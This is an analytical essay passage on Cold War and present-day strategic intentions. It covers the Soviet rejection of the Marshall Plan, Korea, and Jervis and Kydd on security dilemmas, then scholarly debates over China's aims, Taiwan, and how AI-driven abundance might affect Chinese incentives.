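In 1947 the Soviet Union badly needed money. According to Radchenko, the war had destroyed nearly 32,000 industrial enterprises and left 25 million people homeless. On 5 June the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help pay for European recovery if the Europeans drew up a plan together. The United States eventually provided about $13 billion. The Soviet Union took none of it and made its allies refuse too.

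Stalin's government considered the Marshall Plan before rejecting it. Parrish and Narinsky (1994), in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, traced the decision through Soviet records. The ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, warned on 9 June that the Americans wanted a Western bloc directed against the Soviet Union. But the economist Yevgeny Varga told the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States was heading for a slump and had to lend money abroad so that foreigners could buy its goods. If so, Moscow might get credits without accepting harsh terms.

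Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to take part. He brought more than 100 people to Paris for talks with the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, which suggests that he expected serious negotiations. His instructions were to find out how much the Americans would give and to reject any terms that limited a country's control of its own economy.

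The talks broke down over who would plan the recovery. Bevin and Bidault wanted joint committees to examine each country's needs and resources, while Molotov wanted each country to submit its own request. He feared that a joint plan would tie Eastern Europe to the West as a supplier of raw materials. On 30 June, days before he walked out, he received an intelligence report that American and British officials had already agreed to use joint committees, to treat Germany as the key to Europe's economy, and to oppose reparations to the Soviet Union from current German production.

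His suspicions were partly correct. Bevin and Bidault had invited him largely to avoid trouble with the left at home, and both told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. The Americans were willing to include Eastern Europe, but only if its countries stopped orienting their economies almost exclusively towards the Soviet Union. Bevin predicted that Moscow could not hold its satellites against the attraction of American help.

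On 5 July Moscow told its allies to attend the next conference, disrupt it and walk out. Three days later it told them to stay away. By then Czechoslovakia had publicly accepted the invitation, and the Polish foreign minister had told the American ambassador that he was certain Poland would accept. On 9 July Stalin summoned the Czechoslovak leaders to Moscow and told them that the plan was an attempt to isolate the Soviet Union and that their attendance was "a question of friendship". The Czechoslovak and Polish governments both withdrew.

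Polish and Czechoslovak enthusiasm for American aid probably alarmed Stalin more than the money tempted him. The aid's appeal could weaken his control over his allies, whether or not anyone in Washington meant him harm. A larger offer would have made this worse by giving them more reason to turn west. Proposals to share the gains from AI could face the same problem if a rival believes its allies will come to depend on the giver.

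Stalin's fear for his own rule may have added to this. Jervis argues that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression and knew that contact with Westerners would weaken his people's faith in communism. A friendly and generous United States therefore threatened him in a way that an openly hostile one did not.

The refusal fits all three schools. George Kennan, an American diplomat who helped design the plan, took the refusal as a sign that Moscow wanted Europe's industry and workers for itself. According to the Washington Examiner's *Thank Gaddis*, the revisionist Carolyn Eisenberg argued that the recovery programme shut the Soviets out of the richest parts of Germany and so provoked their crackdown in the east. Scott Parrish, whose study makes up most of *New Evidence*, considers the episode more a tragedy than a crime. In his view, both sides thought Europe too unstable to leave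 alone, and each tried to protect its position in ways the other reasonably saw as an attack.

Parrish's account explains the month of hesitation better than the orthodox one does. It also helps explain why Molotov passed up a chance to do damage. American and British officials had worried that Soviet participation would bring endless haggling, so a state that mainly wanted to keep Western Europe weak could have joined the plan and obstructed it. Mikhail Narinsky, in the other half of *New Evidence*, calls the walkout a serious diplomatic blunder. Bidault later said that Molotov had chosen the one course that was sure to make him lose.

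But Parrish probably overstates the Marshall Plan's role in what followed in Eastern Europe. Polish communists had rigged an election in January 1947, and Hungary's non-communist prime minister was forced out a few days before Marshall proposed the plan. The plan may have hastened a takeover that was already under way.

The records of Stalin's thinking are also incomplete and partly inconsistent. Parrish could not establish whether Stalin had read Varga's report, and Jervis mentions a document in which Stalin does not seem especially frightened by the plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The New Cold War History* (1998) claims that Stalin believed until his death that capitalist states would never unite against him. Yet he told the Czechoslovaks that these states were trying to do so. He may have expected the attempt to fail.

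Whatever Stalin expected, his response to the Marshall Plan helped to unite the Western states. In September 1947 the Soviet Union set up the Cominform, an organisation to coordinate European communist parties, and told the French and Italian parties to fight the plan. Violent strikes followed in both countries and moved their governments to the right and closer to the United States.

### Korea, 1950

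Korea is the hardest of these episodes to explain as defence. In early 1950 Stalin approved North Korean leader Kim Il Sung's plan to conquer South Korea, and Kim's army invaded in June. South Korea by itself was no danger to the Soviet Union, but Stalin may have worried that the United States would use it, together with Japan, as a base. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian who has worked in the Russian archives, argues that his main goal in Korea before 1950 was to stop any other power from dominating the whole peninsula. But invading was a dangerous way to do this, and Jervis finds the invasion even harder to explain by security than the pressure on Turkey and Iran.

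Soviet documents indicate that Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea only because he had become convinced that the United States would not fight. Western leaders mistakenly took the invasion as proof that he would run high risks to expand, and American military spending roughly tripled. In Schweller's terms, Stalin behaved more like a jackal than a wolf, so a clear American promise to defend South Korea might have prevented the war, whatever his reason for wanting the South.

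China's motives were different. Mao sent his army into Korea later that year because he believed American troops close to the border would threaten China. American soldiers probably saw the Chinese attack as part of the same communist offensive.

### Jervis on whether it was a security dilemma

Jervis proposed a test of whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, both sides should have been content with the status quo, regretted the conflict and welcomed ways to make their positions stable. Each would have been held back from doing so mainly by the fear that the other would exploit its restraint.

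The United States comes fairly close to qualifying as a security-seeking state. For most of the Cold War, its leaders would gladly have given up further gains for a high degree of safety. But they did not think they could get it, so they tried to weaken the Soviet Union instead. A 1948 official statement of American aims called for reducing Soviet power and fundamentally changing how Moscow conducted foreign policy. Jervis concludes that fear led the United States to seek gains.

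The Soviet Union does not qualify as a security-seeking state. Its leaders didn't want a major war, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help, so freezing the status quo would have meant abandoning their purpose. When they met in Vienna in 1961, Kennedy asked Khrushchev to keep the struggle of ideas from harming either country's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that if Kennedy meant communism should exist only where it already did, conflict was inevitable.

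Jervis largely rejected the idea that the Cold War was a security dilemma. The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being so surprised that he asked Jervis what would count as one if the Cold War did not. Jervis thought the conflict was at best a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get that safety, perhaps because their social systems clash and each feels threatened by the other's existence. Better diplomacy could have settled the dispute over Berlin sooner or slowed the nuclear arms race, but Jervis doubted that it could have ended the Cold War before Gorbachev changed what the Soviet Union wanted.

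Jervis also shows that the answer can depend on where a historian stops asking why. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. If he did it to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, his motive was defensive. Later research suggests that he also wanted to pressure the Western powers in West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But he seems to have wanted that pressure largely to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which sounds defensive.

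### What each side could reasonably infer

Kydd takes the orthodox position. He thinks the Soviet Union could not be trusted, so most Cold War suspicion was well founded. In his account of 1945–50, the United States wanted security and was fairly trusting at first, but Soviet conduct gave it good reason to become less trusting.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence must be to support this conclusion. Suppose two American officials in 1945 each think there is a 20% chance that the Soviet Union is greedy. They later agree on everything it has done but disagree about how a security-seeking state would behave. The table gives each official's estimate of how many times more likely a greedy state would be than a security-seeking one to act as the Soviet Union did.

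| Soviet conduct | Official who expects frightened states to be cautious | Official who expects them to seize buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Eastern Europe | 2 | 1 |
| Pressure on Turkey and Iran | 3 | 1.5 |
| Refusal of Marshall aid | 1.5 | 1 |
| Approval of the Korean invasion | 3 | 2 |
| **Chance that the Soviet Union is greedy, after all four** | **87%** | **43%** |

The officials started with the same estimate and ended 44 points apart. More facts about what happened would not close that gap, because they disagree about what a security-seeking state would have done in Stalin's place. Gaddis and Leffler seem to disagree for a similar reason.

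Both officials, however, have good reason to be wary. Their estimates are both above the mistrust cutoffs in the earlier examples, which were 33% when a surprise attack was survivable and only 5% when defeat was catastrophic. This makes Kydd's first claim, that American mistrust was reasonable, much easier to defend than his second, that the Soviet Union really was greedy.

It is less clear what Moscow should have inferred about the United States. Philip Arena, in a review of Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, points out that stronger states are more likely to be expansionist in Kydd's models, and the United States was by far the stronger power in 1945. The models also predict that rivals will judge an open state's motives more accurately than a secretive one's. Yet Kydd presents evidence that Moscow did not believe the relatively open United States wanted only security.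 Arena adds that the models deal with trust between two states, so they can't explain why the Soviet Union's conduct towards other countries should have counted as evidence of how it would treat the United States.

Stalin had some evidence that the Americans were not aggressive. They cut their armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years, and they did not use their monopoly on the atomic bomb to force him out of Eastern Europe. But they refused to recognise the governments he had installed in Romania and Bulgaria. At a conference in London in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, joked to Molotov that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Stalin ordered Molotov to make no concessions, and the conference ended in deadlock. Radchenko thinks each side had decided that the other understood only force, so each took a hard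 line and gave the other more evidence for its belief.

Historians know far more about these events than either government did. They have learned a good deal from the archives about how Stalin weighed risks, but less about what he ultimately wanted. Radchenko suggests that a lack of documents may not be the reason, because Soviet leaders themselves often could not separate their wish for security from their ideology or ambition. If so, Stalin had no settled "type" that better intelligence could have revealed. American officials could still learn from his conduct that he would retreat from Iran when he met resistance, and that he would not loosen his hold on Eastern Europe in return for money.

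## Whether China accepts or wants to change the present order

The debate over China's aims relies on speeches, official documents, past behaviour and theory, because outsiders can't read Xi Jinping's private papers the way historians have read many of Stalin's.

The debate about China often divides states into status quo and revisionist rather than security-seeking and greedy. A status quo state accepts the present distribution of territory, rules and rank, while a revisionist state wants to change it. These terms describe a state's aims but not its motives. A state that fears invasion may want a neighbour's hills as a barrier, which makes it revisionist but not greedy. A greedy state may also pass for a status quo state by obeying the rules until it is strong enough to break them.

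### Johnston's indicators and the several orders

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, proposed a set of indicators for judging whether a state is revisionist. Three concern its attitude to rules:

- whether it takes part in the institutions that regulate relations between states
- whether it breaks their rules once it has joined
- whether it tries to change the rules in ways that defeat their purpose

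Two concern its attitude to power:

- whether it clearly wants a radical redistribution of power
- whether it acts to bring this about, with military force as a main tool

Johnston found that China behaved more like a status quo power in some respects than its critics acknowledged. The evidence on military power looks less reassuring now. China spends almost $300 billion a year on defence, compared with $810 billion for the United States in 2023. It is rapidly adding nuclear warheads and has built military outposts on islands in the South China Sea.

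The indicators depend on observers agreeing on what the order is. In two 2019 articles, *China in a World of Orders* and *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston argued that there are several orders, with different and sometimes contradictory rules. The table gives his judgements of China on sovereignty, trade and political rights. It adds security, and some American conduct for comparison.

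| Order | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Sovereignty and territory** | Strong support for the United Nations and non-interference, but makes claims in the South China Sea that conflict with the law of the sea | Strong support in general, but invaded Iraq in 2003, and in 2025 President Trump would not rule out force to take Greenland |
| **Trade** | Moderate support: far lower tariffs than in the 1990s, but weak protection of foreign firms' technology | Helped build the system, but has disabled its appeals court by blocking new judges |
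| **Security** | Belongs to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but objects to American alliances in Asia | Defends those alliances, but left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |
| **Political rights** | Least support: opposes outside pressure for democracy and has interned large numbers of Uyghurs | Promotes these rights abroad, though unevenly |

China's record can be mixed even within one order. Between 2014 and 2018, its barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors and rose in ten, though most of the increases were minor and the average level fell somewhat. Johnston also points out that China uses the rules of one order against those of another, for example by citing sovereignty to reject criticism of its human rights record. A single label for China therefore leaves out most of what a rival would need to know, since China could be fairly content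 with the trading system and still be willing to fight over an island.

### Three accounts of China's aims

Mearsheimer applies his general theory to China, so his account does not depend on anything Xi has said. He expects a stronger China to try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, by becoming much more powerful than Japan, India and Russia and pushing American forces out of the region. In a 2021 essay he called the rivalry between the two countries inevitable.

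Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Communist Party has followed a plan for decades. He uses party documents and officials' memoirs to trace three stages. China quietly weakened American influence in Asia after the Cold War, began building its own influence there after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended the effort to the rest of the world after 2016. He thinks fear of the United States helped start the campaign, but that the wish to restore China's greatness would outlast the fear. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Stevens, 2025) similarly attributes to Xi a strategy to regain regional primacy by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

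Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, doubt that anyone can establish as fact that China plans to displace the United States. They note that Beijing has never published a grand strategy under that name, and that Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese strategist, once argued that China had none. The lack of a published strategy is weak evidence, because a government with such a plan would be unlikely to announce it. Their stronger point is that scholars who read the same sources have reached very different conclusions about China's strategy.

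Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue in *What Does China Want?* that China is a status quo power with limited and long-standing aims. In their view, it cares most about keeping its political system stable, and also about its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They acknowledge that China bullies its neighbours but see no sign that it wants to conquer them.

Goldstein (2020) takes a middle position in *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*. Under Xi, he writes, China tries to reassure other states, promotes reform of an order that has helped it rise, and resolutely resists challenges to what the party calls its core interests. This description fits China's uneven record across the orders Johnston distinguishes better than either "status quo" or "revisionist" does.

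### What the party's words can show

Kang and his colleagues examined about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches, using computer-assisted text analysis to track three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". Their main sources were the party newspaper *People's Daily*, speeches by Xi and other senior officials, and the party magazine *Qiushi*, according to Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter that reprints their introduction.

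*What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reports that the phrase about the rising East had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. Kang, Wong and Chan also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers closely and found no wish for China to become a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone. According to a reader's review on the website of the podcast Sinica, they found that the warlike-sounding word "struggle" overwhelmingly referred to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

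It can be hard to establish even whether Xi has used the phrase about the rising East. Kang and colleagues write that he has used it since 2021. The China analyst Michael Swaine found no open source that quoted Xi directly and unambiguously using it, though he allowed that Xi might have done so in private meetings. The two findings may be compatible, because one of the examples Kang and colleagues give is an internal speech from 2023.

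*International Security* published four letters criticising Kang and his colleagues in 2026. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the challenge to conventional opinion but objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in another letter (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026, *Correspondence*), point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. In its May 2025 white paper on national security, for example, Beijing accuses "some countries" of waging trade and technology wars on China. A search for "the United States" would miss such attacks and make the speeches look friendlier than they are. According to Minran Liu's summary in Pearls and Irritations, *We want to know what China wants*, Doshi argues that Kang and his colleagues use evidence selectively and treat missing evidence of ambition as evidence that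 there is none.

Kang and his colleagues replied in the same issue. In their original article, they had already accepted that official statements might be insincere, but argued that lessons for primary-school pupils at least show what the party wants its citizens to believe. Pekingnology adds that a government that has taught 1.4 billion people that China is peaceful would suffer politically if it visibly contradicted itself. It also asks why so many analysts believe the party's threats but dismiss its reassurances.

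One answer is that a state can easily offer reassurance it doesn't mean, whereas a threat can alarm neighbours and unite them. But leaders can also make threats they don't mean, to please nationalists at home. And a government that controls the press may lose little support when it contradicts itself. Imperial Japan told its people that it was freeing Asia from Western rule while it conquered much of the region.

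China's statements that it does not want hegemony are weak evidence of its aims, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China's aims are expansive. Suppose also that a China with limited aims would deny wanting hegemony 95% of the time, and an expansionist China 90% of the time. After hearing the denial, the observer should lower the estimate only to 49%. Repeating the denial thousands of times adds little evidence, because the same government wrote every statement for the same reasons.

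### Settled borders and a larger economy

China's past concessions are better evidence because it gave something up. Kang and colleagues note that it ceded more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. China now has about 9.4 million square kilometres, compared with the Qing empire's 13 million at its height, and it does not claim most of the land the Qing lost. If a China with limited aims were twice as likely as an expansionist one to make such settlements, the observer's estimate of the probability that China is expansionist would fall from 50% to 33%.

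But the concessions China made when it was weak may not predict how it would act with more power. In 2005 the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that China had compromised in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually when the government faced unrest at home and wanted its neighbours' help. If AI made China rich and easy to police, the government would have less reason to compromise.

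The South China Sea claims are also old. In 1948, the Nationalist government published the first official map showing China's line around most of the sea, which then had eleven dashes. The communists later removed two, apparently as a gesture to North Vietnam. China's ability to act on the claim has grown since then. In the 2026 letters, critics object that Kang and his colleagues largely ignore China's clashes with its neighbours, and that China has acted more often and accepted more risk as it has grown stronger.

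This record is also a rough test of how growth affects a state's aims. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Kang and his colleagues find no new territorial claims over that period, which counts against the idea that growing power always creates new wants. But growth did not lead China to drop its claims to Taiwan or the South China Sea, and it paid for the ships and aircraft China now uses to press them. Mearsheimer can reply that the real test has not come, because China is still too weak to behave like a hegemon.

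### Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, and the People's Republic has never ruled it. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so it sees unification as protecting its own territory, and its officials call even the use of force a matter of security. Most people on the island and many governments would consider an invasion conquest.

The dispute is partly about what the status quo is. Most governments have diplomatic relations with Beijing and do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. Kang and his colleagues can call China a status quo power because they start from the diplomatic position. Someone who starts from the fact that Taiwan governs itself would call China revisionist.

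Kang and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders would want Taiwan even if it had no military or economic value. If so, they want it for reasons other than safety, which is a limited form of greed by Glaser's definition. Chan (2024) disagrees in *Taiwan and the Danger of a Sino-American War*. He thinks strategic interests and security concerns on both sides drive the dispute more than values such as national reunification do.

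The historical evidence that China's claim to Taiwan is fixed is strong but not perfect. In 1895 the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang protested ceding the island to Japan, and in 1943 the Allies promised its return to China. The Communist Party's present view is old, but the party has not always held it. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the communists would support a Taiwanese struggle for independence from Japan.

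Glaser thinks that China and the United States would have little reason to fear each other if Taiwan were not in dispute. The Pacific makes invasion of either homeland virtually impossible, and both countries have nuclear forces that can survive an attack. But the two governments disagree about Taiwan's political status and about whether force is an acceptable way to settle it. He thinks the logic of the security dilemma makes this dispute worse, although the dispute is not strictly a security dilemma itself. Weapons that could only defend Taiwan would still alarm China, because they might encourage the island to declare independence and would weaken China's ability to coerce it. Buying defensive weapons, the usual remedy for a security dilemma, therefore fails here.

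*Scared Strait*, a RAND commentary by Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), rejects the security dilemma more firmly. It responds to the scholars Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen, who had urged Washington and Taipei to do more to reassure Beijing. Kuo and his co-authors agree that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, and that China and the United States may be caught in a spiral. But they think China and Taiwan are not, because Beijing plainly wants control of the island and would exploit concessions.

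The practical disagreement is about what Chinese leaders think will happen if they wait. Suppose they value unification with Taiwan at 10 points, and a war would do them 4 points of harm and succeed half the time. War is then worth 1 point (half of 10, minus 4). If they see a 20% chance of eventually getting Taiwan without a war, waiting is worth 2 points, so they wait.

Now suppose the United States sells Taiwan weapons that cut China's chance of winning to 45%, so that war is worth only 0.5. If the sale also convinces Beijing that Taiwan is slipping away, and the chance of unification without war drops to 3%, waiting is worth 0.3, so the sale makes war more likely even though it makes war less attractive. But if the sale doesn't affect Beijing's hopes, or if the weapons cut its chance of winning to 40%, China keeps waiting. The first case supports those who want more reassurance, and the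 other two support Kuo and his co-authors.

Scobell and He favour reassurance. They think Beijing will probably not attack while it believes its policy of "peaceful reunification" is working. They cite a precedent from 2003, when President George W. Bush, standing beside the Chinese premier, publicly rebuked Taiwan's president for trying to change the status quo. Beijing regarded this period as a rare success in mutual reassurance.

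Their proposal to persuade Beijing that "peaceful reunification" is working could encourage more coercion of Taiwan. By their own account, the policy now means harassment at sea, flights near the island and economic pressure, all intended to wear down Taiwanese will to resist. Bush's rebuke avoided this problem because it opposed a change in Taiwan's status without promising unification.

Unification might also change what China wants. If Taiwan is the only thing China wants beyond safety, gaining it would leave China content. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official under Trump, instead expects the Philippines or Vietnam to be the next target. Scobell and He think the near-term chance of China seizing Taiwan is extremely low. If China did seize it, they expect that China would try harder to dominate the nearby seas and might then seek a sphere of influence over the whole western Pacific.

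### The United States as Beijing sees it

Chinese leaders infer American intentions from the size of American forces, much as American analysts infer China's intentions from the size of its forces. Scobell and He report that Chinese leaders see the United States as the main threat to both the country and party rule. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5% of Chinese respondents said that the United States wanted to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system. State media and respondents' caution with pollsters may have influenced these answers. However, about 80% viewed American citizens neutrally or positively, so respondents did not simply dislike everything American.

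By Johnston's indicators, the United States looks mostly like a status quo power in Asian security, since it wants to keep its alliances and military position there. It looks more revisionist on political rights, because it has asked other governments to change how they rule. A Chinese official who fears for the party's survival will care most about those requests. Beijing also suspects that the United States is slowly changing the status quo over Taiwan. In December 2025 Trump announced an $11 billion arms package for the island, the largest ever, and two months later Xi told him to handle such sales with "extreme caution".

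An American official would answer that China's own military build-up made the weapons necessary. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* doubts that either country's intentions are purely defensive. If both are mixed states, each has some good reason to fear the other, and neither can end the rivalry just by explaining its intentions better.

### What AI abundance would give China

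The three accounts lead to different expectations about a much richer China.

| Account | What China wants | What abundance would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Mearsheimer** | Regional dominance, for safety | Provide the means to seek it, and satisfy nothing |
| **Doshi** | First place, and influence over the world's rules | Help only if China's rivals grew more slowly, since rank is relative |
| **Kang and colleagues** | Stable party rule, growth and its existing claims | Help with growth and probably stability, but leave the claims in place |

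Only the last account gives much support to the hope that abundance would calm China. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* lists regime stability, prosperity and territorial integrity as Beijing's enduring priorities. AI could provide prosperity directly and might, less certainly, make the regime more stable, but it could not give China control of Taiwan. Some analysts think China wants the island for its chip factories. Cheap chips from elsewhere would remove that motive, but Kang and his colleagues consider it minor.

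Abundance could even make a war over Taiwan more tempting. Take the utility function used earlier, u = −1/c, and suppose Chinese leaders would gain 0.5 units of utility from taking Taiwan, whatever their income. At an income of 0.5, a war that destroyed 30% of that income would lower their utility by 0.86, which is more than the gain and so enough to deter them. At an income of 500, losing 30% would lower their utility by only 0.0009, because they would still be enormously rich, so most of the economic deterrent would be gone.

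The deterrent returns if war would destroy the abundance. A fall from 500 back to 0.5 would be a loss of 2.0, far more than Taiwan is worth to these leaders. The strength of this deterrent therefore depends largely on how much of their new wealth Chinese leaders expect to survive a war. The risk of nuclear war would deter them at any income.

Relative growth also affects how long Beijing is willing to wait. If China expected AI to make it steadily stronger relative to Taiwan and the United States, it could hope that Taiwan would eventually give in. If American chip controls convinced China that it was falling behind, it would think its chances in a war were better now than later. Declining players in the bargaining experiments were in the same position, and they often fought early.

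### What the evidence from 2026 should change

In January 2026 Xi purged Zhang Youxia, vice-chair of the commission that runs the armed forces. Scobell and He take the purges as a sign that Xi does not fully trust his generals or their ability to win. This is a reason to think an invasion is less likely in the next year or two, though Xi might also be replacing commanders who had doubts about a war. Either way, the purge provides evidence about readiness and timing but almost none about whether Xi wants Taiwan or what he would want afterwards.

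China's new five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, is little evidence of whether China accepts the present order or wants to change it. The plan's emphasis on technology, economic resilience and steady development fits a government preoccupied with problems at home as well as one preparing to withstand sanctions in a war. The AI talks with the United States are also little evidence, because neither side gave up much.

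The letters in *International Security* weaken one argument that China's aims are limited, but they do not prove that China wants to lead the world. They give a fair observer reason to rely less on word counts and more on China's conduct. Their most worrying evidence is that China now takes more risks over the same claims. A government that thought China's aims were limited could keep that view and still prepare for a more dangerous dispute over Taiwan.

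Liu asks both sides what evidence would change their minds. It would count heavily against Kang and his colleagues if China claimed land it has never claimed, or tried to control territory it recognises as a neighbour's. Doshi and Mearsheimer should reconsider if a stronger China accepted binding limits in the South China Sea, or cut back its flights near Taiwan after an American assurance that it could have ignored without consequence.

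In 2015, Glaser proposed a larger test in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and China would in return settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a lasting American military role in East Asia. If China refused, it would reveal aims beyond Taiwan. But an expansionist China might accept the deal, take the island and break its promises later. By then, the United States could not easily restore what it had given up.
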